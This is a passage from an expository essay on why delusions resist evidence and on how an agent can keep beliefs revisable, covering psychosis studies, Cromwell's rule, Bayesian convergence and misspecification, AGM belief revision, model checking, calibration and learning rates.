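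The wider evidence for a bias against disconfirming evidence is weak. Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, graded 128 analyses from 16 meta-analyses on criteria such as sample size, precision and agreement between studies. They found no good-quality support for this bias, but they did find moderate-quality evidence that people with psychosis jump to conclusions in tasks like the beads task, with medium to large effects.

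Their results for "belief inflexibility" look stronger, with medium to large links to how firmly people hold their delusions. But some measures of inflexibility consist of questions about the delusion itself, such as how likely the patient is to be mistaken about it. A patient who is certain that her neighbours are filming her will answer 0%. Her score then reflects the symptom it is meant to help explain, and Samson and colleagues warn that this overlap may have inflated the results.

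Another approach is to study people in the general population who sometimes have mild psychotic experiences. Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis*, asked 90 people to imagine two footballers with poor aim who kick from the same spot at different goals. Participants saw where up to ten balls went, then said who had kicked the last one. The players had a 10% chance of swapping after each kick, so the same player took all ten kicks in only about 39% of full sequences. Participants therefore should have given late kicks more weight than early ones.

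Most participants did this quite well, and on average they made the same choice as an ideal reasoner on about 86% of trials. The researchers then compared the 18 people who scored highest on a questionnaire about psychotic experiences with the 18 who scored lowest. The high scorers gave less weight to the last two kicks. They also seemed to adjust less when a kick suggested a swap or when they were already unsure, but this result was no longer significant without one participant who had a past diagnosis of psychosis.

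The football task also shows how hard it is to identify the fault behind a rigid belief. Participants' choices implied estimates of how often the players swapped that ranged from 0.03% to 41% of the time. Someone who thinks the players almost never swap has good reason to stick with her early conclusion. She is wrong about how often they swap, but she may be weighing each kick correctly given that mistake. Murphy and colleagues found only mixed evidence that these estimates varied with psychotic experiences.

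The most direct test of the proposal is Halverson's study of patients. A statistical analysis grouped their scores into four factors: mood, self-reported biases, general cognitive ability, and belief updating. The belief updating factor came mainly from the task with changing explanations, along with how often people switched lakes. It was the only factor linked to how strongly patients held their main delusion, but this link fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.060) and was absent on a second questionnaire about a wider range of unusual beliefs. The study also measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether poor updating causes conviction.

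There is some evidence that people with delusions discount contrary evidence in general, but not much. This weakens the proposal less than it seems to, because a delusion can be limited to one subject. As the Arkansas judges recognized, a person can be deluded about his daughter and reason well about everything else, so his fault might never appear in a task about fish.

### Why delusions last

Lincoln and colleagues found 74 published accounts of why delusions persist, but only two focused on persistence, and the rest were mainly about how delusions begin. The largest group, with 25 accounts, was based on thinking habits and emotions, followed by 18 accounts based on Bayesian models of the brain. Three explanations are especially useful to compare because each gives a different reason why contrary evidence has no effect.

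According to the Bayesian explanation, the brain predicts sensory input and combines each prediction with the actual input, giving more weight to whichever seems more reliable. A delusion begins when trivial input gets too much weight. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe a person who notices the pattern of door colours on a street, feels that it must mean something, and concludes that an unknown organization is sending a message. But a brain that gives too much weight to new input should also give up its beliefs easily, yet delusions persist. One answer is that only low-level expectations are weak, while high-level beliefs, including the delusion, become unusually strong and shape perception so that new events seem to fit them.

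Lincoln and colleagues raise three problems for this answer. It doesn't explain why only some people develop such beliefs, or why a weighting fault would affect only some levels of the brain's hierarchy without distorting many other beliefs. It also doesn't explain why some patients realize that their delusion is false, but only briefly. If high-level beliefs shape perception, that insight should change what they perceive, and the delusion should not return.

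The two-factor explanation deals mainly with delusions about a single theme, such as the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. A familiar face normally causes a stronger bodily response than a stranger's, but in people with this delusion it doesn't. A man may therefore see a woman who looks exactly like his wife and respond no more strongly than he would to a stranger. This accounts for the content of the delusion. But people with damage to a lower central part of the frontal lobes also lack the stronger response, and they don't think their relatives are impostors, so Capgras patients must have a second problem. Max Coltheart and his colleagues think this second factor is damage to the right frontal cortex, which prevents the person from using new evidence to revise the belief.

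Of the three explanations, this one is closest to a weight of zero. It may well be right for some patients with brain injuries, but it is less convincing as a general explanation. Healthy people also cling to discredited beliefs, as in the suicide-note experiment. Lincoln and colleagues therefore doubt that a marked deficit is necessary for a delusion.

The avoidance explanation doesn't require any fault in weighing evidence. Suppose a man stays at home because he thinks his neighbours will attack him if he goes out. Nobody attacks him, but he expected to be safe indoors, so he learns nothing from being safe there. He might respond well to evidence from a walk down the street, but he never takes the walk. Studies of healthy people have found avoidance and defensive behaviour among the strongest predictors of paranoia, and treatments that reduce such behaviour have had promising results. The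 explanation works less well for people who think they have special powers, since they often aren't afraid, and for patients who keep meeting other people and remain deluded.

Motives can add to any of these. An explanation brings relief to someone who is confused and frightened, and giving up a delusion after years of acting on it may be humiliating. If someone thinks that wrongly trusting an enemy is far worse than wrongly suspecting a friend, he may also keep a suspicion on slight evidence, much as Stich's rats avoided a food that had probably done them no harm. This can justify acting cautiously, but it doesn't make the suspicion more likely to be true.

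None of these explanations has strong support. Most of the proposed causes are more common in people with delusions, but Lincoln and colleagues know of no study showing that reducing a proposed deficit or bias has a large effect on how long delusions last. They conclude that a combination of causes is more plausible than any single one.

On the avoidance explanation, a belief can last for decades because its holder never meets the evidence that would change his mind. DSM-5 defines delusions as beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence, so how long someone has held a belief doesn't settle whether it is a delusion. To settle that, somebody has to find out how he would respond to the evidence.

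### Conspiracy theories and missing feelings

A common objection to distinguishing delusions by their resistance to evidence is that people without delusions also resist evidence. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, give as examples prejudices, flattering beliefs about oneself, ideological beliefs and, above all, conspiracy theories. If resisting evidence made a belief pathological, a large part of the population would have pathological beliefs. They also point out that strange content doesn't distinguish delusions from other beliefs either, since some people with no diagnosis believe that leading Democrats are Satan-worshipping cannibals.

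One account judges whether a belief is pathological by what produces it. Everyone sometimes miscounts, forgets things or misapplies a rule, which its proponents call everyday malfunctions. On their view, a belief is pathological only if it comes from an abnormal malfunction in how the person forms or evaluates beliefs. They argue that delusions about a single theme generally don't meet this condition any more than conspiracy theories do. A Capgras patient's missing response to faces may be pathological, but on their view his belief isn't.

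This objection shows that a delusion in the clinical sense must involve more than resistance to evidence. If no record of missed cases would ever change the mind of the doctor with the bad rule, her belief is as fixed as any delusion, but no psychiatrist would diagnose her. Rodrigues and Banzato suggest that clinicians also respond to a break between the patient and the people around him, who no longer share his sense of what is reasonable. Conspiracy theorists usually have others who agree with them, and so does the doctor if her colleagues learned the same rule. DSM-IV made a similar exception for beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture.

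The exception is reasonable for deciding who needs treatment, but it would be an odd standard of rationality, because a man's delusion would become less irrational if he persuaded his neighbours to share it. It seems better to treat rationality and the need for treatment as separate questions. How a person responds to evidence distinguishes a mistake from a fixed belief, and further facts about the person's health and life determine whether a fixed belief is a clinical delusion.

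A second objection is that some deluded people are responding to evidence, because their experiences are strange. A man who feels nothing when he sees his wife has some reason to think something is wrong. Coltheart and his colleagues even argue that inferring from this experience that she is an impostor is rational by Bayes' rule, and that the only fault is in keeping the idea afterwards. Under the Arkansas rule, a belief with any basis in evidence is not a delusion, so a Capgras patient might count as merely mistaken.

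How strongly an experience supports a belief depends on which explanations a person compares. Suppose a man starts with odds of one to a million that an impostor has replaced his wife, and the missing feeling of familiarity is 1,000 times as likely with an impostor as with her. After one such experience, the odds are still only one to 1,000. If he treats each day's experience as independent evidence, they reach 1,000 to 1 in favour of an impostor by the third day. But the experiences aren't independent, because a single brain injury would produce the same missing feeling every day. A brain injury also explains the feeling at least as well as an impostor does, and it is far more common. Once he considers that possibility, his experience gives him no reason to favour the impostor explanation.

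The objection is still partly right. His belief is a bad answer to a real question, and he may not know enough about the brain to think of a better one. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett also mention the philosopher Carolina Flores's suggestion that people with delusions can still respond to contrary evidence, but that motives and repeated strange experiences mask this ability. This would fit the patient who admitted that nobody could be filming her but still felt watched.

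### Whether a belief has to be revisable

If Flores is wrong about some patients, and nothing could ever change their minds, there is a further question about whether they have beliefs at all. Helton, in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that they don't:

1. Anyone who believes something, and has strong and undefeated evidence against it, is rationally obliged to revise the belief.
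2. Nobody is rationally obliged to revise a state unless she is able to, given the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So anyone who believes something is able to revise it when she has evidence of this kind.

Helton supports the second, less obvious step with examples. A person who can't read Mandarin is not obliged to correct a belief because of evidence in a Mandarin text, even if she could learn the language one day. Similarly, someone who reaches the limit of her mental capacity partway through a long proof is not obliged to draw the next conclusion, even though she has all the evidence for it.

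Helton requires a fairly modest ability. It doesn't have to be voluntary, just as people can recognize a voice without deciding to. It also differs from an inclination, so a person can be very reluctant to change her mind and still have a belief. For example, someone may be too fond of a friend to accept that the friend has stolen from her. Her affection is a mental state rather than a lack of skill, so if she would accept the evidence once the affection faded, she has the ability.

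Bortolotti and Miyazono defend the ordinary view that delusions are beliefs. They suggest that responsiveness to evidence may be an ideal for rational beliefs rather than a requirement for all beliefs. They point to superstitions, prejudices and scientists' loyalty to their theories, which people call beliefs even though evidence often fails to shift them. Another objection is that delusions don't guide action. One patient, for example, said that the nurses wanted to poison him but ate the food they gave him. Bortolotti and Miyazono reply that people without delusions also fail to act on what they believe, and that illnesses such as schizophrenia reduce motivation.

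These examples are effective against the view that beliefs must usually follow the evidence, but less so against Helton's view, because a superstitious person may be able to change her mind even if she never does. If most deluded patients keep that ability, Helton can also agree that most delusions are beliefs. The remaining disagreement is about states that a person is unable to revise.

In a case Helton describes, Sheryl has excellent evidence that her local farmer's market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view, but her mind is otherwise intact. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, her friends keep telling her, and she even walks through the market by accident one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. On Helton's view, Sheryl no longer believes that the market is on Fridays, and must be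 assuming or pretending that it is.

This is hard to accept, since Sheryl says the market is on Fridays, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Helton replies that none of these is enough for belief. People who deceive themselves can sincerely assert what they don't believe, someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student can draw conclusions from the supposition that a triangle has four sides. But each of these people lacks something Sheryl has. The student, for instance, would never sincerely say that a triangle has four sides. Helton thinks lifelong fantasies might come closer to her case, because they can guide behaviour in many situations.

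Declan Smithies, Preston Lennon and Richard Samuels (2022), in *Delusions and Madmen*, deny that a person must be at least minimally rational to have beliefs. They accept that real delusions refute only the most demanding versions of this requirement. Against the weaker versions, they imagine people whose beliefs are far more disordered than any patient's, and argue that we can still conceive of these people as having beliefs. The strength of their argument depends on how much one trusts judgements about such extreme cases. Sheryl's case, which is much closer to ordinary life, seems to support their view.

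The better reply to Helton is to question her second step. That step is plausible if an obligation is something we could reasonably blame a person for ignoring, and nobody should blame Sheryl. But Titelbaum evaluates states, not people, and by that standard Sheryl's view about the market is rationally defective whether or not she can help it. Her inability to revise it is therefore no reason to deny that it is a belief.

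Sheryl's case also shows how the legal and clinical definitions differ. Under the Arkansas rule she is only mistaken, because her belief began with good evidence. Under DSM-5's wording she has a delusion, though a mundane one. The clinical wording describes her better, because the flyers and her friends' advice would have corrected a mere mistake.

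## How an agent can hold its beliefs as revisable

A brain lesion prevents Sheryl from changing her mind about the market. An agent with a healthy brain can also end up with a belief that no evidence would change, because the agent started out too certain or never considered the truth as a possibility.

There are three main accounts of how an agent can remain open to revision. On the first, it keeps its credences below 1. On the second, it believes some things without any doubt but has a procedure for giving them up. On the third, it treats its theories as working models, which it uses without believing them and replaces when they fit the data badly.

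### Keeping credences below 1

Cromwell's rule is to reserve credences of 1 and 0 for logical truths and logical falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley thought that even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese deserves a small credence, perhaps one in a million. An agent that gave it 0 would not change its mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

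Suppose an agent follows this advice and is 0.999999 confident that the moon is not cheese (odds of 999,999 to 1). Each sample she sees is three times as likely if the moon is cheese as if it is not. Her credence is 0.65 after 12 samples and falls to 0.39 after the 13th. In the earlier example, an agent who started at 0.99 needed five such observations to fall below one half. Each extra nine in the starting credence requires only about two more observations. If she starts with a credence of 1, no number of samples will lower it.

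This is a good argument for the rule, because the doubt it requires has almost no drawback. Few decisions would change if an agent gave a belief a probability of 0.999999 instead of 1.

For someone like the clerk, who gets some of her totals wrong, the exception for logic should cover only the logical truths she can reliably recognize.

Bayes' rule also creates certainties of its own. When a doctor updates on a test result in the usual way, her credence in the result itself becomes 1. If the laboratory later phones to say that it mixed up two samples, the rule gives her no way to take the result back. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that nobody knows any fact for certain, proposed a version that avoids this. Suppose the line was bad and she is only 0.9 sure that the technician said "normal". A normal result would lower her credence in poisoning from 0.8 to 0.57, and an abnormal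 one would raise it to 1. She then averages the two:

0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.61

If a written report arrives the next day, she can change the 0.9 and repeat the calculation.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Cromwell's rule puts almost no limit on an agent's initial credences. That would matter less if evidence eventually brought agents' credences close together. Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and another has 0.1, and both see ten observations that are each three times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Their credences rise to 0.999998 and 0.9998, so the gap of 0.8 almost disappears.

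Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under certain conditions, an agent who updates by Bayes' rule has probability 1 of converging on the true hypothesis as data accumulate. These conditions include that the true hypothesis is among those she considers and that the hypotheses differ in the data they predict. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a similar result about agreement. If two agents see the same evidence, update by Bayes' rule and agree about which events have probability 0, then each is certain that their predictions will converge.

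Neither theorem specifies how long convergence takes. A more serious limitation is that "probability 1" means probability 1 by the agent's own starting credences. An agent who is certain of a falsehood therefore satisfies Doob's theorem trivially, because she is sure that she has already reached the truth. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, recalls a result by David Freedman from the 1960s that illustrates this limitation. When each observation has infinitely many possible outcomes, typical starting credences (in a technical sense of "typical") fail to converge for typical truths, although one well-behaved class of starting credences always succeeds.

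So the theorems answer the complaint that starting credences are arbitrary, but only when the truth is already among the agent's hypotheses, which it often isn't.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them is true. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) states that the assumptions of a Bayesian analysis are almost never exactly right, and that collecting more data generally doesn't fix this.

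For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent considers only two possibilities, that the chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.8, and gives each a credence of one half. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds in favour of 0.5 are about 4,700 to 1, so she is 0.9998 confident in the false belief that the coin is fair. Further tosses will tend to make her more confident. She obeyed Cromwell's rule for both of her hypotheses but gave every other bias a credence of 0.

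Robert Berk showed in 1966 what happens in such cases. Under certain conditions, the agent's credence piles up on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. For a coin with true chance *t* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

*t* × ln(*t*/*h*) + (1 − *t*) × ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *h*))

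With *t* = 0.6, this gives 0.020 for the hypothesis of 0.5 and 0.105 for the hypothesis of 0.8. On average, each toss adds the difference, about 0.085, to the log odds.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose the coin is fair and she considers only two chances of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head then triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, there is a 62% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least six, which would make her more than 99.8% confident in one of the two false hypotheses. Given enough further tosses, she will become just as confident in the other.

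According to *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), the closest hypothesis also need not be meaningful when the data contain outliers, because the divergence that measures closeness is so sensitive to them. Suppose nine instruments read 10 and a broken one reads 100. An agent who assumes that all ten have the same normally distributed error will settle near the average, 19, which is far from every reading.

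### A flat line and fifty wiggly curves

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayes' rule can fail to settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. In their simplest experiment, a computer tossed a fair coin for each point on a graph. On heads, it chose *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to 0 plus random noise. On tails, it put the point at (0, 0). The best prediction of *y* is therefore 0 for every *x*, which is a flat line.

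The learner's hypotheses ranged from flat lines to polynomial curves of degree 50, and all of them shared the false assumption that the noise was equally strong everywhere. They included the correct flat line, and flat lines had substantial credence at the start. But after 100 points, the learner's average prediction was a wiggly curve that fit new points poorly.

In the main experiments, the learner had 50 possible input variables, of which only four mattered. Ordinary updating performed excellently when the noise really was equal everywhere. When half of the points were noiseless, it predicted badly, chose the wrong number of variables and overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data to do so with 100 variables than with 50.

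This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over many hypotheses, and the average can predict well even when each hypothesis predicts badly. The complex curves agree closely at *x* = 0, where half the data are, and disagree elsewhere, so together they give confident predictions at 0 and vague ones everywhere else. This matches the uneven noise better than any single hypothesis can, so Bayes' rule keeps credence on curves that are individually terrible. In one run, a warning sign had appeared by about the 90th point, an event with a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the learner's own assumptions.

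They fix this by raising each likelihood ratio to a power below 1, which they call the learning rate. This is the same weight *w* that described a stubborn person's response to contrary evidence, but here it applies to favourable evidence too. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries 25 weights between 1 and 1/256. For each weight, it predicts every data point in order from the ones before it and adds up the errors. Each error is the one expected from a single hypothesis drawn at random according to the current credences, so the averaging that caused the trouble can't lower the total. SafeBayes then keeps the weight with the smallest total.

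In the polynomial experiment, the chosen weight was about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the assumption about noise was false, and only slightly worse when it was true. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their test case was "evilly chosen", and they didn't prove that ordinary updating would fail forever. They cite later work in which SafeBayes helped on real data, but add in their supplementary material that it cannot fix some problems of misspecification.

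The biased coin is one of them. With a weight of one half, 100 tosses give odds of only 68 to 1 in favour of a fair coin, but 200 tosses bring the odds back to 4,700 to 1. Lowering the weight slows the agent's approach to a false hypothesis. It can also help her find the best hypothesis on her list, but it can't add the true one to the list.

### Full belief without doubt

The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s helped found the study of belief revision, thought that an agent can be certain of something now and still revise that belief later. On his view, an agent who fully believes something doesn't count its falsehood as a serious possibility, so her credence in it is 1. She can still have good reason to stop believing it later. For example, she might find that her beliefs have come to contradict one another, or she might want to give a rival theory a fair hearing.

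This conflicts with Cromwell's rule but not with the arithmetic behind it, because Levi's agent gives up a certainty without using Bayes' rule. She first removes the claim from what she takes for granted, then decides what credence it deserves.

Every calculation takes something for granted. When the doctor lowers her credence in poisoning from 0.8 to 0.57, she assumes that the test misses one poisoned patient in three and that the sample came from this patient. She could assign credences to these assumptions too, but only by making further assumptions.

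One objection to Levi's view is that if the doctor has a credence of 1, she is committed to betting that she is right at any odds. She may be sure of the patient's name, but she shouldn't stake her house on it to win a penny. Levi's defenders could reply that being offered such a bet gives her a reason to reopen the question. That seems fair, though her certainty then depends on nobody raising the stakes.

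### Adding and removing beliefs

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, the same Makinson who had described the preface paradox, published the standard theory of how to change full beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that their theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that includes everything that follows from its members. Nobody believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so Levi read such a set as what an agent is committed to believing. The theory has three operations:

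- **Expansion** adds a sentence and all that follows from it, and removes nothing.
- **Contraction** removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it.
- **Revision** adds a sentence and keeps the result consistent. To revise by *p*, the agent contracts by "not *p*" and then expands by *p*.

Consider the doctor with the bad rule, and suppose she holds three beliefs about a patient:

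1. His test was normal.
2. If his test was normal, he has not been poisoned.
3. He has not been poisoned.

An agent holds three beliefs, and the third, that a man was not poisoned, follows from the other two. She then learns that he was poisoned. If she simply adds this, she contradicts herself, so she first has to contract by the third belief. Deleting only that belief is not enough because it still follows from the first two, so she has to give up at least one of them as well.

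| What she keeps | What she believes after the revision |
| --- | --- |
| The test report | His test was normal, and he was poisoned anyway |
| The rule | He was poisoned, so his test can't have been normal |
| Neither | He was poisoned, and she has no view about the report or the rule |

All three results are consistent, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to accept. Gärdenfors proposed that agents rank their beliefs by usefulness in inquiry, which he called entrenchment, and give up the least entrenched first. Agents who do this generally keep laws of nature, which explain a lot, and give up single facts instead.

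The advice could backfire for this doctor. Her rule explains more than a single report does, so if she ranks it higher, she will keep it and conclude that the laboratory made a mistake. She could do the same with every missed case for the rest of her career. She can use the theory to revise her beliefs consistently given a ranking, but she needs some other way to find out that her ranking is bad.

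Two of its requirements are also controversial. One, called Recovery, is that an agent who gives up a belief and then restores it should regain every belief she lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. A reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery implies that she should again believe Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for that was the novel.

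The other requirement, called Success, is that an agent revising her beliefs always accepts the new sentence. An agent who followed it would believe whatever she heard last. Some later theories drop this requirement because it can be reasonable to reject a report.

Credences handle the accumulation of weak evidence better than the theory does. The theory can't represent how the five weak observations together overturned a belief held at 0.99, because a sentence is either in the belief set or out of it. The theory applies once an agent has decided to accept something, and credences help her decide.

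### Models to test and replace

Both of these accounts assume that an agent believes her theories, at least to some degree. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that social scientists use models that everyone knows to be false, so it makes little sense to ask how probable such a model is. They think a statistician should fit the model by Bayes' rule and then check whether data simulated from it look like the real data, because a bad match shows where to change the model.

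Their main example is a study of how income affects voting in the United States. They began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect in every state. When they plotted the model's curves against survey answers, the fit was poor. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the new model also failed, especially when they added ethnic groups, so they allowed more complicated patterns. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

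A check of this kind would have helped the agent with the biased coin. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, she is more certain than ever that the coin is fair, because the only alternative she considered fits the data even worse. But a fair coin would produce 600 or more heads less than once in a billion runs of 1,000 tosses. She would have noticed this poor fit if she had compared her favourite hypothesis directly with the data, because Bayes' rule only compares her hypotheses with each other.

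Gelman and Shalizi also blame the standard philosophy for bad habits. They have met Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in whether their models fitted the data, because they thought a Bayesian model is subjective and so nobody can or should test it.

A Bayesian can answer that the agent should have started with more hypotheses. That would have worked for this coin, but any set of hypotheses leaves something out. If she had treated every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her estimate after 60 heads in 100 tosses would have been about 0.6, with no need for a separate check. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, an agent who considers every possible bias and assumes that the tosses are independent will settle on 0.5 and never notice the pattern.

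A stronger reply is that improbability alone does not count against a model. If a coin is fair, every exact sequence of 100 tosses has the same tiny probability. Someone who counts heads already suspects a bias, and someone who counts alternations suspects a pattern, so each check relies on an alternative that a Bayesian could write down and compare with the fair-coin model.

A third defence, in Jewson's review, accepts that the model is false. Bayes' rule gives the spread of credence that minimizes the sum of two quantities, its average misfit to the data and its distance from the starting credences. This is true whether or not any hypothesis is correct, so someone who wants that balance has a reason to use the rule even with a false model. But the defence only justifies the update, and doesn't give the agent a way to find out that her best hypothesis is a poor one.

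On balance, Gelman and Shalizi have the better argument for agents with limited time. Checks depend on alternatives, but a vague suspicion is enough, and a statistician can look at a graph before she has any rival model. They say less about when a misfit is bad enough to justify a new model. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that his philosophy is underdeveloped. Checking and updating are also harder to separate than they seem. In the 2014 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen say that SafeBayes works loosely like a model check, because it picks a low weight only when credence fails to concentrate as the model predicts.

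An agent can use all three accounts together. The doctor calculates her credences about what is wrong with each patient by taking it as settled that the test misses one poisoned patient in three. Suppose she looks back at 100 confirmed poisonings and finds that 60 had normal results. If her figure were right, the chance of seeing so many would be less than one in a million. She should stop treating the figure as settled and estimate it again. Doing so is much easier if she has recorded which diagnoses relied on it.

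### Calibration and the Brier score

Looking back over 100 cases is also how an agent can check her credences themselves. She is calibrated if, for every number *q* that she states,

share of true claims among those stated at *q* = *q*

*Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (2019) generalizes this condition to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. In practice an agent has only finitely many claims, so the match can only be approximate.

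Suppose an agent states 100 claims at 0.9 and 70 of them are true. She is overconfident by 0.2. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far her credences were from the outcomes. It is the average of

(stated credence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Each true claim adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81:

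(70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25

If she had stated all of them at 0.7, her score would have been

(70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) ÷ 100 = 0.21

The improvement of 0.04 is the square of her overconfidence. No single number would have scored better than 0.7, so she can't improve her expected score by stating a credence she doesn't have.

She is now perfectly calibrated, but she still can't tell the true claims from the false ones. Someone who knew only that 70% of such claims are true would do just as well. Another agent might state 60 of the same claims with 0.9 confidence, of which 54 are true, and the other 40 with 0.4 confidence, of which 16 are true.

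| Agent | Calibrated? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States every claim at 0.9 | No | 0.25 |
| States every claim at 0.7 | Yes | 0.21 |
| States 60 claims at 0.9 and 40 at 0.4 | Yes | 0.15 |
| States the true claims at 1 and the false ones at 0 | Yes | 0 |

The last three agents are all calibrated and know very different amounts. Calibration shows only that an agent's stated confidence is accurate on average.

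Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. In a town where it rains on 80% of winter days and 20% of summer days, a forecaster answers "Will it rain?" with 0.8 in winter and 0.2 in summer. She always answers "Will it stay dry?" with 0.5, because half of all days are dry. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but on a winter day they add up to 1.3. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) shows that calibrated answers have to be coherent on average, as hers are over the whole year, but not in each case. An agent's credences can also be perfectly coherent but badly calibrated, and the agent can't discover this by checking them against each other.

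### Certain of being calibrated

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule is certain that her daily forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. This holds for all days together and for any subset that a computer program could pick in advance, such as even-numbered days or days with a forecast above 0.9. This is because if she expected snow on only 60% of the days for which she forecasts 0.9, she would already be forecasting 0.6 for those days.

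Belot objects that this certainty is misplaced, starting from an argument by David Oakes and Dawid. Suppose an adversary controls the weather and sees each forecast first. He makes it snow whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 0.5, and keeps it dry otherwise. The forecasts below 0.5 are then too low by more than 0.5 on average, and the rest are too high by at least 0.5. So no forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather.

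Belot argues that sequences on which a forecasting method never becomes calibrated are typical. He uses a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and dry days by as many days as they like. However accurate the forecasts have been so far, the second player can add days that go against them until the average error on either the high days or the low days reaches 0.25. Since she can do this on every turn, the forecasts never become calibrated. Mathematicians call a set of sequences "meagre" if the second player can always keep the final record out of it, and they treat meagre sets as negligibly small. For every forecasting method, the sequences on which it succeeds form a meagre set, yet a Bayesian agent has to be certain that it will see a sequence on which its own forecasts succeed.

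In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) makes the same complaint about the convergence theorems, and says that they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. In one of his examples, an agent sees an infinite string of binary digits one at a time and must work out whether it encodes a rational number, in which case the digits eventually repeat. For any Bayesian agent, there are infinitely many strings that would keep her from converging on the truth. Roughly, one can build such a string for an open-minded agent by showing her a repeating pattern until she expects it to continue, breaking the pattern until she no longer expects it to, and then starting another.

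*Pride and Probability* (2024) notes that Belot's argument depends on a topological notion of what is typical, not a probabilistic one. The two can disagree completely. If somebody tosses a fair coin forever, the probability is 1 that the share of heads approaches one half, but the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set, which makes them topologically atypical. If an agent had to treat meagreness as a guide to what will happen, she would have to doubt that a fair coin comes up heads half the time. This greatly weakens the claim that she should expect to fail.

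Other defenders accept that agents should be able to doubt their own success. One way to allow this is to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. The theorems depend on that rule, so an agent that drops it can have such doubts. But Gong et al. argue that some credences proposed as "modest" are deceptive, since they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

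Belot is right about the weaker claim that Dawid's theorem gives an agent no independent evidence that she is calibrated. The doctor with the bad rule could be coherent, and the theorem would then apply to her too. She can find out how well calibrated she is only by writing down her credences and counting how often she was right, which is also how researchers test language models' calibration.

### Revising too readily

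An agent who changes her mind after every error can do as badly as one who never changes it. Suppose a belief is true, and each observation has a one in four chance of counting against it. If the belief were false, that chance would be three in four. Under Bayes' rule, each contrary observation therefore divides the odds on the belief by three, and each favourable one multiplies them by three. An agent who drops the belief at the first contrary observation has a 94% chance of dropping it within ten observations. If she instead starts with 0.99 confidence and follows Bayes' rule, the chance that her confidence ever falls below one half is only 1 in 243.

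That calculation assumes that the truth stays the same. Often it doesn't, and old evidence goes out of date. Psychologists describe how people track changing quantities with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

Here *α* is also called the learning rate, but it is not the same quantity as Grünwald and van Ommen's learning rate. When *α* = 1, the agent's belief matches the latest observation, and when *α* = 0, her belief never changes.

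Suppose a slot machine pays out 70% of the time, and the agent estimates that figure from a series of wins (1) and losses (0). Even if the machine never changes, her estimate fluctuates, and a higher learning rate makes it fluctuate more. But if the owner changes the machine's odds, a higher learning rate helps her estimate catch up sooner.

| Learning rate | Typical error while the machine stays the same | Plays needed to close 90% of the gap after a change |
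| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1 |

No single rate is best for every machine. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Stochasticity is noise in the outcomes, which calls for a lower learning rate because each outcome says less about the true value. Volatility is change in the true value, which calls for a higher one. For a quantity that drifts by small random steps, the best long-run rate satisfies

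*α*² ÷ (1 − *α*) = variance of each step ÷ variance of the noise

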